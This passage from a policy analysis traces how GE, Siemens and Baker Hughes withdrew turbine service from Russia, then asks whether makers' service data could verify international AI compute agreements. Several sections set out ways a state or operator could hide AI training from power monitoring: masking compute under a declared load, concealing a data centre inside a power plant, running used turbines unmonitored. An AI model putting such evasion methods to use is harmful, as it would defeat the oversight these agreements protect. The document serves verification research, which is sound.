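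In the same month, an Inter RAO company acquired Siemens Energy's transformer factory in Voronezh. An industry source quoted in Interfax's *Siemens Energy continues winding down Russian assets* (2022) put the combined price of the two deals at about €25 million. Siemens Energy (2022) attributed €200 million of that year's €647 million net loss to Russia. Power Technology reported that Hitachi Energy, another large transformer maker, sold its Russian business to the local managers in February 2023. Losing a maker would affect transformer owners more slowly than turbine owners, because transformers need so little maintenance.

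STGT kept its initials but replaced "Siemens" in its name with the Russian word for "modern". Its maintenance records presumably stayed with it. If so, until October 2022 an inspector could have asked a company under German control how many hours a Siemens turbine in Russia had run, but after that the best records belonged to a company owned by two Russian ones. Siemens Energy may have kept copies, but they would have started to go out of date immediately.

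### How the power stations managed

Unipro has published the most detailed account of operating without GE. The German energy company Uniper owns 83.73% of it, but the Russian state took over management of those shares in April 2023. Uniper already had poor visibility into its plants by then, and it told investors that it hadn't been able to exercise operational control since the end of 2022. The owner and the maker lost their influence over the same turbines within about six months of each other, so an inspector can't assume that a foreign owner can supply what a foreign maker no longer can.

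Unipro responded by setting up its own repair centre. According to Interfax's *Unipro sees General Electric refuse to service CCGT power units in 2023* (2024), the centre's specialists assessed the gas turbines at Surgutskaya GRES-2, a power station in western Siberia, at the end of 2023. They concluded that the turbines could keep running until their next full inspection. Unipro also looked for other contractors to refurbish the spare parts it had in stock, and hired Russian factories to copy parts that it used to import.

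Unipro needed those parts for three major inspections, one planned for 2024 and two for 2025. According to its annual report, *Годовой отчет ПАО «ЮНИПРО» за 2025 г* (2026), it finished the first, at Shaturskaya GRES near Moscow, in January 2025, and the other two, at Surgut, in May and December. Unipro claims to be the first Russian company to carry out planned major inspections of such units without the manufacturer, and it now offers to do the same for others.

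Contractors from what Unipro calls "friendly states" helped inspect these turbines, so some foreign engineers have looked inside them more recently than GE has. These engineers could describe the wear on the parts and perhaps say how many hours the turbines have run, though their contracts may forbid it.

Unipro's power stations generated 58.5 terawatt-hours in 2025, their highest output in ten years and 3.2% more than in 2024. This is weaker evidence about the GE turbines than it looks. The three units that Unipro inspected have about 1.2 gigawatts between them, roughly a tenth of the company's capacity, and most of the rest burns gas or coal to drive steam turbines. At Unipro's average utilisation of 59.1%, the three would produce:

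1.2 gigawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.591 ≈ 6.2 terawatt-hours

If the GE turbines' output had fallen by a third, Unipro would have lost about 2 terawatt-hours. Its other units could have made that up, including an 830-megawatt steam unit at Surgut that returned from modernisation in March 2025. The three inspections are better evidence that the GE turbines were still in use, because Unipro would be unlikely to have paid for them if it had no hope of running the turbines.

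The Nyagan power station, also in western Siberia, has three Siemens turbines. In 2014, Siemens agreed to service the whole 1,254-megawatt plant for six years (NS Energy, 2014). In 2026 the plant signed a new six-year agreement with STGT, a former Siemens subsidiary, according to the Russian news site www1.ru. STGT is to carry out 14 minor inspections and three major ones, restore worn parts and supply three new sets of turbine blades. The 2014 deal covered more of the plant, including the steam turbines.

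An outsider can estimate from the announcement how much Nyagan's owner expects to run the turbines. Three turbines over six years make 18 turbine-years, and STGT will carry out 17 inspections in that time. If the turbines follow CEPA's schedule, with a visit about every 8,000 hours, then:

17 × 8,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 7,600 hours per turbine per year

One major inspection per turbine fits that estimate, since 7,600 hours a year for six years is close to the 48,000 hours at which CEPA places a full overhaul. The true running hours could be lower if frequent starts or calendar dates trigger some of the visits. The estimate is also a forecast, not a measurement. But anyone can calculate it without access to sensors, and it would give reason to doubt a claim that the plant was about to close.

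Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, now also services foreign gas turbines. www1.ru's *General Electric and Siemens gas turbine repair mastered at Rosatom* describes a Rosatom service centre that did almost 100 jobs on GE and Siemens turbines in 2025. Some were routine borescope inspections, in which an engineer passes a small camera into the machine, and others were major repairs. Alexander Ikonnikov, who heads the centre's parent company, said unscheduled repairs had become less frequent since Rosatom took over all the maintenance. The information comes from Rosatom's press service, which gave no figures for earlier years, so it shows the centre is busy but not that its repairs are as good as the makers' were.

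### Paying owners to spare their turbines

In 2022, as a precaution, Russia's grid authorities let owners of foreign turbines save them for emergencies. Under the temporary rule, an owner that was having trouble with service could ask the grid operator to start a turbine only if its district ran short of capacity. Russian power stations earn a capacity payment for being available, on top of their electricity sales, and the owner accepted a cut of up to 10% in that payment, according to Interfax's *Mechanism to preserve resources of foreign power turbines not extended* (2025). Owners had to tell the grid operator every month whether they wanted the arrangement.

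The rule makes sense because gas turbines wear out through use. Suppose a turbine can run for 12,000 more hours before it needs new blades that nobody can supply. It would last two years if it ran for 6,000 hours a year. It would last 24 years if it were kept in reserve and ran for 500 hours a year, though every emergency start would shorten that.

The rule lapsed on 1 January 2025. Fyodor Opadchy, head of the grid operator, said that generating companies had shown no great demand for an extension and that the situation didn't appear to be critical or getting worse. The energy ministry had reported that 13 of 22 gigawatts of gas turbine units in Russia had used less than half of their standard service life.

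Low demand is some evidence that owners were coping, since those who had the most trouble finding parts had the most to gain from the rule. It may also mean that the price was too high. A turbine in reserve earns almost nothing from selling electricity, so its owner would lose much more than a tenth of the capacity payment. An owner short of parts might have preferred to run a turbine until the money stopped coming in. The ministry's figure is also less reassuring than it sounds, because turbines last for decades but their hot parts need replacing every few years. A turbine with most of its life left can still be a few months from needing new blades.

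The monthly requests would have been useful to an inspector because they gave the grid operator a current list of the foreign turbines that owners were trying not to use. No maker could have compiled that list after leaving. A turbine on the list wasn't necessarily off, because the operator could call on it during a shortage.

### Evidence of failures and costs

There is little clear public evidence that foreign turbines broke down because their makers left. Most reports on the turbines' condition come from the companies that own or repair them and the officials responsible for the grid, all of whom have reasons to describe the replacement of Western firms as a success. National statistics don't settle the question either. Unipro's report gives the main grid's output for 2025 as 1,166 terawatt-hours, slightly more than consumption, but the units with GE turbines are such a small part of the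 system that many could have failed without changing those totals much.

The evidence of trouble is better for the Russian equipment that replaces foreign machines. According to www1.ru's account of a discussion in the upper house of parliament, Russian turbines are ready to run only about 70% of the time, against 95% for foreign ones, because they need servicing more often and repairs take longer. That is a difference of about 2,200 hours, or three months, a year. Opadchy also said that many plants, even modernised ones, had very high failure rates just after replacing turbines or boilers. Owners want the authorities to exempt new types of unit from fines for their first year.

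These figures describe new Russian machines, so they can't show what happened to GE and Siemens turbines after 2022. They do show why an owner would work hard to keep a foreign turbine running. If the 95% figure is recent, it would suggest that most foreign turbines have stayed in good order without their makers' service, but it may be a long-standing average or come from the makers' own brochures.

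Russian Gas Turbines, a joint venture that includes GE, wrote off 4.1 billion roubles on one large model because GE decided not to develop gas turbine production in Russia. The venture also delayed its target for making 90% of a smaller model locally until 2027 at the earliest. It lost 4.8 billion roubles in 2022, compared with 0.28 billion in 2021. Plant owners also paid for spare parts, repair centres and imported specialists, but Unipro's accounts of its own inspections don't give the cost of the change.

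Preparation also helped. The power company T Plus told Kommersant that GE's departure was expected and that it had enough spare parts for the time being. TASS added that neither the United States nor the EU had yet directly sanctioned gas turbine components, including the hot gas path parts that wear fastest. Less notice and a complete ban on parts might have done more damage.

### Baker Hughes and Russia's gas export plants

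Liquefied natural gas (LNG) is natural gas cooled to about −162°C so that tankers can carry it. Gas turbines often drive the very large refrigeration compressors that cool the gas, and other turbines may generate the plant's electricity. Each complete production line at an LNG plant is called a *train*.

In June 2022 Kommersant, citing Baker Hughes's Russian contractors, reported that the company had stopped servicing all of Russia's LNG projects. According to The Moscow Times' *Baker Hughes Withdraws From Russia’s LNG Projects* (2022), Baker Hughes recalled its service engineers from two running plants, Yamal LNG in the Arctic and Sakhalin-2 on the Pacific coast. It also recalled project engineers from Arctic LNG 2, which was still under construction, and stopped delivering equipment there. Baker Hughes, which had suspended its Russian business interests in March, did not confirm the report.

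The contractors thought that the decision put the operation of foreign equipment in question and would make it impossible to supply spare parts. The Barents Observer's *American engineers deal blow to Russian Arctic oligarch* predicted that both Arctic projects would soon run into trouble. They fared very differently:

| | Yamal LNG | Sakhalin-2 | Arctic LNG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State in June 2022 | Running since 2017 | Running | First train unfinished |
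| What Baker Hughes reportedly withdrew | Service engineers | Service engineers | Project engineers and new equipment |
| Turbines | In place | In place | About half of the first train's seven installed |
| What followed | Exports of about 20 million tonnes a year in 2023 and 2024 | Exports of about 10 million tonnes a year in 2023 and 2024 | First LNG in December 2023, first known delivery to a buyer in August 2025 |

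Yamal LNG was already producing about 20 million tonnes a year when the engineers left, so its exports hardly changed. To keep the plant running without the makers' service, Novatek, the Russian company that leads both Arctic projects, may have used up its spare parts, found other engineers or accepted a greater risk of breakdowns. The prediction that running plants would soon falter was wrong for at least two and a half years.

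Before it withdrew, Baker Hughes was due to supply about 20 LM9000 turbines, each producing up to 75 megawatts, for the three trains of Novatek's Arctic LNG 2 project. Seven were for the first train, according to Natural Gas World's *Novatek eyes Turkish power solution for Arctic LNG-2 following Baker Hughes' exit*. If three or four had arrived, the first train lacked 225 to 300 megawatts of capacity. In August 2022 Kommersant's sources expected Novatek to fill the gap with a floating power plant of 300 to 400 megawatts from the Turkish firm Karpowership.

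The missing turbines can't explain the whole delay, or perhaps even most of it. In March 2022, three months before Baker Hughes reportedly left, Novatek said it would pause development of its Arctic projects after France's Total halted new investment in Russia. The EU had also banned deliveries of LNG technology. The first train still made its first LNG in December 2023, the year Novatek had planned.

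Selling the gas was harder, because US sanctions imposed directly on Arctic LNG 2 in November 2023 had deterred buyers and shipowners, and the project was short of tankers that could travel through ice. These problems would have held up exports even if Baker Hughes had delivered every turbine. The later trains are better evidence of the effect of undelivered turbines, because they were further from completion and had lost all or nearly all of theirs.

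Comparing the plants therefore suggests that refusing equipment does more harm than refusing service. The comparison is rough because Yamal LNG and Sakhalin-2 escaped the sanctions that stopped ordinary buyers from dealing with Arctic LNG 2, and because no Russian LNG plant lost only its turbine deliveries.

### Counting tankers

Baker Hughes's engineers at Yamal LNG would have known which turbines were running on any given day. After they were recalled, outsiders could still estimate how much gas the plant produced, because all of it leaves by sea. Large ships carry transponders that broadcast their identity, position and draught (the depth of the hull below the waterline). A tanker that spends a day at the terminal and leaves sitting several metres lower than when it arrived has probably loaded a cargo.

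If each tanker carries 75,000 tonnes, a plant that makes 20 million tonnes a year fills about 267 of them, or around 22 a month. If production halved, departures would drop to about 11 a month, and the change would become obvious within a couple of weeks, once the plant's storage tanks had run down. Counting departures gives a good estimate of total output over a month, but it gives no information about an individual turbine and can't distinguish a breakdown from planned maintenance.

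Crews can falsify the positions their ships broadcast. In August 2024 satellite images showed a tanker loading at Arctic LNG 2 while its transponder gave a false position. The false signal could not hide the loading from satellites because the ship had to be at the terminal. Satellites can also detect the heat from gas that a plant burns off in flares, but a plant may do this while starting up or having problems, so a bright flare is poor evidence of steady production.

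There was less outside evidence about Russian power stations than about the LNG plants. Unipro published its total output and the dates of its major inspections, and www1.ru listed the work planned at Nyagan. An inspector could learn from these that the turbines were in use, but only months later and only because the companies chose to publish the information. A data centre is more like the power stations than the LNG plants, because it ships no cargo that an observer could count.

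### The conflict between leverage and visibility

A maker that services a plant has some leverage over it, because it can threaten to stop. The maker's own engineers and sensors also let it see how the plant is running. Once it withdraws service, it can no longer make that threat, and it usually loses that information too.

The two don't disappear at the same speed. GE could close its monitoring system in an afternoon, but a healthy turbine doesn't stop because its maker has left. The owner only feels the loss at the next major job, or at a breakdown if one comes first:

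years until the loss is felt = hours left before the next inspection ÷ hours run per year

A turbine with 12,000 hours left that runs for 6,000 hours a year will last two more years. If the owner also has spare parts good for another 24,000 hours, and people who can fit them, it will last six. At a data centre, where the same turbine might run for 8,000 hours a year, these periods would fall to 1.5 and 4.5 years. Withdrawing service would therefore affect a data centre sooner than most power stations, but still far too late for a government that wanted to shut it down within a week.

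Unipro completed its first major inspection without GE nineteen months after GE stopped work, and by then it had its own repair centre and Russian suppliers. A threat by GE to withhold that inspection would now have much less force. Unipro's offer to service other companies' turbines, along with the work of STGT and Rosatom, weakens the same threat across the country. Owners who have learned to manage without the makers may also see no reason to reconnect the monitors if relations improve.

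The threat to withdraw service is therefore most useful before anyone carries it out. From March 2022 to June 2023, GE kept servicing Russian power plants after stopping its other business in Russia. Its customers still depended on it, and it could presumably still monitor their turbines. But Russian power stations were also getting American help during the war, which the US government was no longer willing to accept, and the delay gave owners time to stockpile parts.

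A maker's withdrawal also stops the readings from every plant in the country at once, so an inspector can no longer treat missing readings as a reason to suspect any one plant. A law like Order 1015 would have the same effect.

A government could try to stop the service but still collect the turbine data. OFAC can license exceptions to its ban, so it could have let GE keep receiving data from Russian plants and warning them about dangerous faults. The operators would have needed those warnings, or something else of value, as a reason to stay connected. But the warnings are a large part of what customers pay a monitoring centre for, so the government would have had to leave some of the service in place to keep getting the data.

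## How service data would fit proposals for verifying AI agreements

War cut Russia's power stations off from the companies that made their equipment, and probably ended those companies' data connections to it. Negotiators could write an AI agreement that keeps the makers connected. Researchers have published detailed proposals for checking such agreements since 2024. Most cover electricity but include little about the companies that service the machines supplying it.

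### What the proposals say about power and suppliers

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, include energy monitoring among ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centres. A government could estimate how much computing a site in another country had done by obtaining grid data through espionage or by using devices that measure activity on the grid. They warn that these rough measurements may catch only large breaches, and that a violator could hide a data centre inside a power plant.

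Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that power use can reveal secret sites. They estimate that a data centre with 5,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, needs about 6 megawatts, similar to some 5,500 American homes. Several sites of that size could train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart would rather track the chips, which come from fewer than 20 factories. But they do see a use for power readings at known sites, where an inspector could record the chips' power draw while reviewing the code running on them, and later check only that the draw still matched.

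*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. Governments would find existing chips through power monitoring, intelligence, supply chain records and inspections, then move them into monitored facilities.

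*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) contains the proposal closest to asking a turbine maker for service data. It suggests that public statements and private documents from data centre suppliers could help reveal hidden sites, because data centres need many specialised components besides chips. The paper treats this as a supplementary method, meaning one that is too narrow or too easy to evade to rely on alone. Its two-sentence entry on suppliers doesn't mention service contracts. Elsewhere, the paper notes that suppliers' employees and data centre maintenance staff could blow the whistle on violations.

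*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals, including these four, into categories. Five of the eight proposals include power monitoring, but the paper has no category for service contracts or makers' remote monitoring. Wasil and colleagues don't mention service contracts either. Service data therefore seems to be largely missing from the main proposals.

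Koopmanschap and Barten also point out that power monitoring requires the utility's cooperation, and that an operator can avoid the utility by generating its own electricity. Turbine makers' readings might help fill this gap.

### Confirming that a declared site runs as stated

Suppose an AI company declares that a campus with its own turbines draws a steady 120 megawatts to answer users' queries. If the company cooperates, the turbine maker can send output data to an inspector, who compares it with the declaration. An output of 150 megawatts would leave 30 megawatts unexplained, enough for about 25,000 H100s by Scher and Thiergart's figure.

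An indifferent operator might leave its monitoring connected for the fault warnings but do nothing to help the inspector. The equipment maker would then have the readings but would usually need the customer's permission or a legal order to release them. These records could be quite reliable, because the operator would not have sent them with an inspector in mind.

An uncooperative operator can break the agreement while keeping its total power use at the declared level. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, studied how much computing an operator could hide from a perfect, tamper-proof power meter. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, none of which the meter measures. An operator can therefore run its declared work more efficiently than usual and use the energy it saves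 for undeclared work.

Their measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips suggest that the meter is a weak constraint. In the worst case, it can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in its declared format. (The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format.) Real hardware may not reach that upper bound, but a schedule they constructed hides at least 41%. If the inspector can also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and other restrictions apply, the bound falls to about 6%. A maker's readings would be worth much more combined with such checks than alone.

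Long averages create another problem. Suppose the 25,000 unexplained H100s each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 40% of their peak. Together they perform 10¹⁹ a second, so they would reach the draft treaty's limit in:

10²⁴ ÷ 10¹⁹ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours

A training run that draws an extra 30 megawatts for 28 hours raises the site's average for a 30-day month by only 1.2 megawatts. On a base of 120 megawatts, that is a 1% increase, which an inspector would probably attribute to the weather. Hourly readings would show the increase clearly, unless the operator paused other work to make room for the run.

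### Confirming that a site declared idle is idle

Checking a shutdown is much easier, because the inspector doesn't need to know how much computing each megawatt-hour supports. Scher and Thiergart point out that switched-off chips draw no power. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an article of the draft treaty under which hardware is powered off if inspectors can't clear it any other way, and is continuously checked to make sure it stays off.

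An idle campus still needs electricity for lights and security. If that load is 1 megawatt, an inspector might set an alarm at 3 megawatts, which would detect a cluster of 5,000 H100s but not one of 1,000.

A cooperative operator could let the maker report every turbine's output and the utility report its meter reading. It could also let the maker's engineers remove a part the turbines need to run, and let the maker report any order for a replacement. With an indifferent operator, the inspector would have to allow for test runs, since owners occasionally start backup turbines to check that they work. A resisting operator could disconnect the monitor or bring in generators the maker doesn't know about.

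The value of the maker's evidence depends on how often it would detect a running site and how often it would wrongly suggest that an idle site was running. Suppose an inspector initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a site declared idle is running. Suppose also that, in a given month, the maker's readings would reveal half of the running sites and raise a false alarm at 1% of the idle ones.

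Out of 1,000 such sites, 100 are running and the readings reveal 50 of them. The other 900 are idle and produce 9 false alarms. After an alarm, the chance that the site is running is:

50 ÷ (50 + 9) = 85%

The remaining 941 sites produce no alarm, and 50 of those are running, so after a month of silence the chance is:

50 ÷ 941 = 5%

An alarm would easily justify an inspection, but silence only halves the inspector's suspicion. Better detection mostly improves the evidence from silence:

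| Share of running sites detected | Chance the site is running after an alarm | Chance after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 9% |
| 50% | 85% | 5% |
| 95% | 91% | 0.6% |

The 10% row might describe an operator who resists monitoring, and the 95% row one who cooperates and has a meter on every generator and grid cable. The false alarm rate affects the meaning of an alarm more than the detection rate does. If test runs raised the false alarm rate to 10%, an alarm from the system with 50% detection would mean only a 36% chance that the site was running. The inspector could avoid most of these alarms by asking for test dates in advance and ignoring runs of under two hours.

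A long silence may be little more convincing than a short one, because a site that goes undetected in January probably does so for a lasting reason, such as a grid connection that the maker doesn't monitor, and would go undetected in February too. With 50% detection, three silent months would reduce the chance that the site is running to 1.4% if each month were an independent test. If the same half of the running sites went undetected every month, the chance would stay at about 5% however long the inspector waited. A single visit to look for other power cables would then be more useful than another year of readings.

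### Finding a site nobody has declared

An operator that is hiding a site won't help inspectors find it, so any cooperation has to come from equipment makers, service companies and other customers. This makes finding a hidden site much harder than checking a known one.

GE Vernova monitors about 3,000 turbines. Suppose that one of them secretly supplies an AI facility, and that software looking for suspicious patterns of use has the same 50% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate. It would raise about 30 false alarms, against half a chance of a true one:

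0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 30) = 1.6%

Steady, heavy use wouldn't show that a site runs AI, because smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 American cryptocurrency mining sites, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts.

Honest customers could make the search far more effective by letting the makers disclose where their turbines are and what they are used for. If these disclosures accounted for 2,900 of the 3,000 turbines, only about one false alarm would remain, and any alarm would have a 33% chance of identifying the hidden site. Even a list of 30 suspects is short enough to check with satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that such images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts if nobody has tried to conceal them.

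Service data could also help detect a data centre inside a power plant, a case that Wasil and colleagues describe. Satellite images would show an ordinary power station, and the turbines would appear to be running normally. Suppose the turbine maker records an output of 400 megawatts, the station uses 8 for its own pumps and fans, and the grid operator receives 330. The remaining 62 megawatts have gone somewhere else, and would be enough to run about 50,000 H100s. Finding this gap requires both records, because the maker doesn't know how much power the grid received and the grid operator may not know how much the turbines produced.

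Service data would make it fairly easy to find an operator that isn't trying to hide its site, such as a company that didn't realise it had to declare it. The equipment maker would have the address because its engineers need to get there. A state determined to hide a site could avoid the main makers by buying used turbines through a dealer, maintaining them itself and leaving the monitors disconnected. It could also connect the site to the grid by claiming it was a factory.

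A state that evades the makers might expose itself in other ways. Baker and colleagues give the example of a government that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies have experience of such work, so the government might have to hire one whose employees could reveal the project. Few dealers and repair firms handle large used turbines, and their staff might wonder why a buyer claiming to run a paper mill wanted 100 megawatts and no monitoring.

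However, the method works only for large sites. The draft treaty would prohibit groups of more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal computing power, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s need about 20 kilowatts, and no maker of large turbines or transformers would notice a load that small. A hidden network of 6-megawatt sites could run on ordinary diesel or gas engines.

### A maker's sensors and an inspector's own

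Inspectors could also install their own meters. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that a small group of engineers was working on technology that could make a slowdown possible. Researchers have begun to test what power meters could contribute to verification.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of AI training would raise false alarms. In October 2026, Kimpson, Baker and Graham estimated the false-alarm rate using simulated data centres in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

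In simulations, power use rises and falls about once a second during training but varies irregularly when the facility is answering users' queries. Detection software splits five minutes of readings into short overlapping pieces, finds the strongest rhythms in each, and looks for one that persists while drifting slowly. It detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%, when the operator didn't try to hide the training.

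They also tested eight ways of hiding the training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the software. It hid the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the software still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, training an equally good model this way also took roughly two to four times as much computing.

These results don't apply to a turbine maker's data, because the method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. GE's five-minute efficiency checks are far too slow, and even Mitsubishi Power Aero's one reading a second would lose most of the rhythm. The simulations also left out batteries big enough to flatten the load completely, and the method would flag some non-training loads that have a similar rhythm.

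The simulations assume that the inspector installs and owns the meter, and that the meter would show signs of any tampering. A maker's sensors are in a building that the operator controls. The two kinds of instrument compare as follows:

| | Maker's sensors | Inspector's meter |
|---|---|---|
| What they measure | One machine | All the power in a cable |
| Frequency of readings | Set by the maker for finding faults | Chosen by the inspector |
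| Protection from the operator | Usually little | Seals and tamper-evident cases |
| Past records | Often several years | None from before installation |
| When available | Now, where the owner has monitoring | After the operator grants access |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has experience with a similar problem, because some of the instruments it uses at nuclear plants belong to the operator or serve both sides. The agency has to establish that readings from shared equipment come from the right sensor and that nobody has altered or replaced them. It also uses seals with unique identifiers, which inspectors examine when they visit, as Wasil and colleagues describe. Baker and colleagues suggest that data centres could have tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's.

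An inspector could apply the same principle to a turbine, most simply by clamping a portable meter around the generator's cables for a day and comparing its readings with the maker's record. If they agreed, the inspector would know the maker's sensor was accurate that day. Sealing the sensor and its wiring afterwards would give some assurance that it stayed accurate, because the operator would have to break the seal to disturb it. But a broken seal wouldn't show what the operator did, and the inspector might not discover it for months.

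Signing the readings would let the inspector detect changes made to them on the way. The sensor would contain a secret number, called a private key, and use it to calculate a code from each reading, its time and a running count. Anyone with the matching public key could check the code. If the operator changed 50 megawatts to 20, the code would no longer match. If the operator replayed readings from a quieter day, their dates would be wrong, and if it deleted readings, there would be a gap in the count.

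The sealed sensor has to sign its own readings. If GE's on-site computer signed them instead, the signature would prove only that the computer had sent those figures, and the operator could have altered them before they reached it. Even with signing inside the sensor, an operator who stole the sensor's key could sign false readings. Scher and Thiergart warn of a similar weakness in AI chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracts such a chip's private key can make another chip impersonate it.

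Signatures would also reduce the need to trust the maker. A Chinese inspector has little reason to accept GE Vernova's word about an American campus. But if both governments had examined the sensor's design and could check its signatures, GE Vernova couldn't change the data it delivered without being detected.

Seals and signatures don't cover power that bypasses the sensor. The IAEA inspects nuclear plants during construction to check for hidden rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues propose similar checks for data centres. For the power supply, inspectors would need to look for extra cables and generators.

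### A minimal arrangement

An agreement could start with the makers' existing data and add sealed sensors later. A minimal version would depend on the operator's consent and might work like this:

1. The operator gives the inspector the serial number of every generator at the site and names the company that monitors each one.
2. The operator signs a consent allowing those companies to release two figures per machine each month: its fired hours and its average load while running. They also report how many hours of readings are missing.
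3. The operator submits its own figures before it sees the companies' versions.
4. If the figures differ by more than 5%, or more than 24 hours of readings are missing, the operator has ten days to explain. If the explanation is poor, the inspector may visit.
5. Once a year the inspector visits anyway, reads the hour counters and counts the generators.

Suppose a company declares that its campus, which has no grid connection, used an average of 90 megawatts in a 30-day month. The maker reports:

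| Turbine | Fired hours | Average load while running, MW | Energy, MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 720 | 30 | 21,600 |
| 2 | 720 | 30 | 21,600 |
| 3 | 700 | 30 | 21,000 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 | 300 |

The turbines produced 64,500 megawatt-hours in 720 hours, an average of 89.6 megawatts, which fits the declaration. If the company had declared the site idle, the first row alone would have disproved that claim. For a campus with a grid connection, the inspector would also need the utility's figures.

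Monthly figures would protect most of what an operator wants to keep secret. They would show a competitor roughly how large the site was, but not when the company trained a model or how often its equipment failed. The equipment makers already collect the data, so the extra cost should be small.

### Objections to the arrangement

Few dishonest operators would consent to a voluntary scheme, but it could still help a company that wanted to prove its compliance. A binding agreement could make consent a condition of running a large site. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right, and that in nuclear non-proliferation such a refusal can be presumed to indicate a more serious one. An agreement would also have to stop governments from closing the connections by law, as Russia and Lithuania have partly done.

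A more serious objection is that monthly figures are too coarse to enforce a limit on training. The 28-hour run described earlier would change the monthly average by 1%, well inside the 5% tolerance. The companies could also report each month's highest hourly load, which would expose a sudden rise from 120 to 150 megawatts without revealing much else. But an operator could keep the hourly load at 120 by pausing its declared work during the run, and the reported figures would not change. The arrangement could help enforce a shutdown or a cap on a site's power, but a limit on training would need checks on the chips themselves.

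Inspectors who can clamp their own meter to the main cable should do so, because the meter would be more trustworthy than the maker's data and could take readings much more often. The maker's data would still provide a second record and cover the months or years before the meter arrived. It could also be available sooner, since Baker and colleagues list the design of suitable sensors and tamper-proof enclosures among the unsolved problems, and Kimpson and colleagues have tested their detection method only on simulated data.

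Makers may have the strongest commercial objection, because if one company reported to inspectors and its competitors didn't, some customers would buy from the competitors or cancel their monitoring. Inspectors would then lose data, and customers who cancelled would no longer be warned about dangerous faults. The agreement could reduce this risk by requiring that every generator at a large site be monitored by a company that reports to inspectors, whoever built the machine. This rule would be hard to enforce on rented trailers and second-hand turbines, which can change hands several times before anyone tells the maker.
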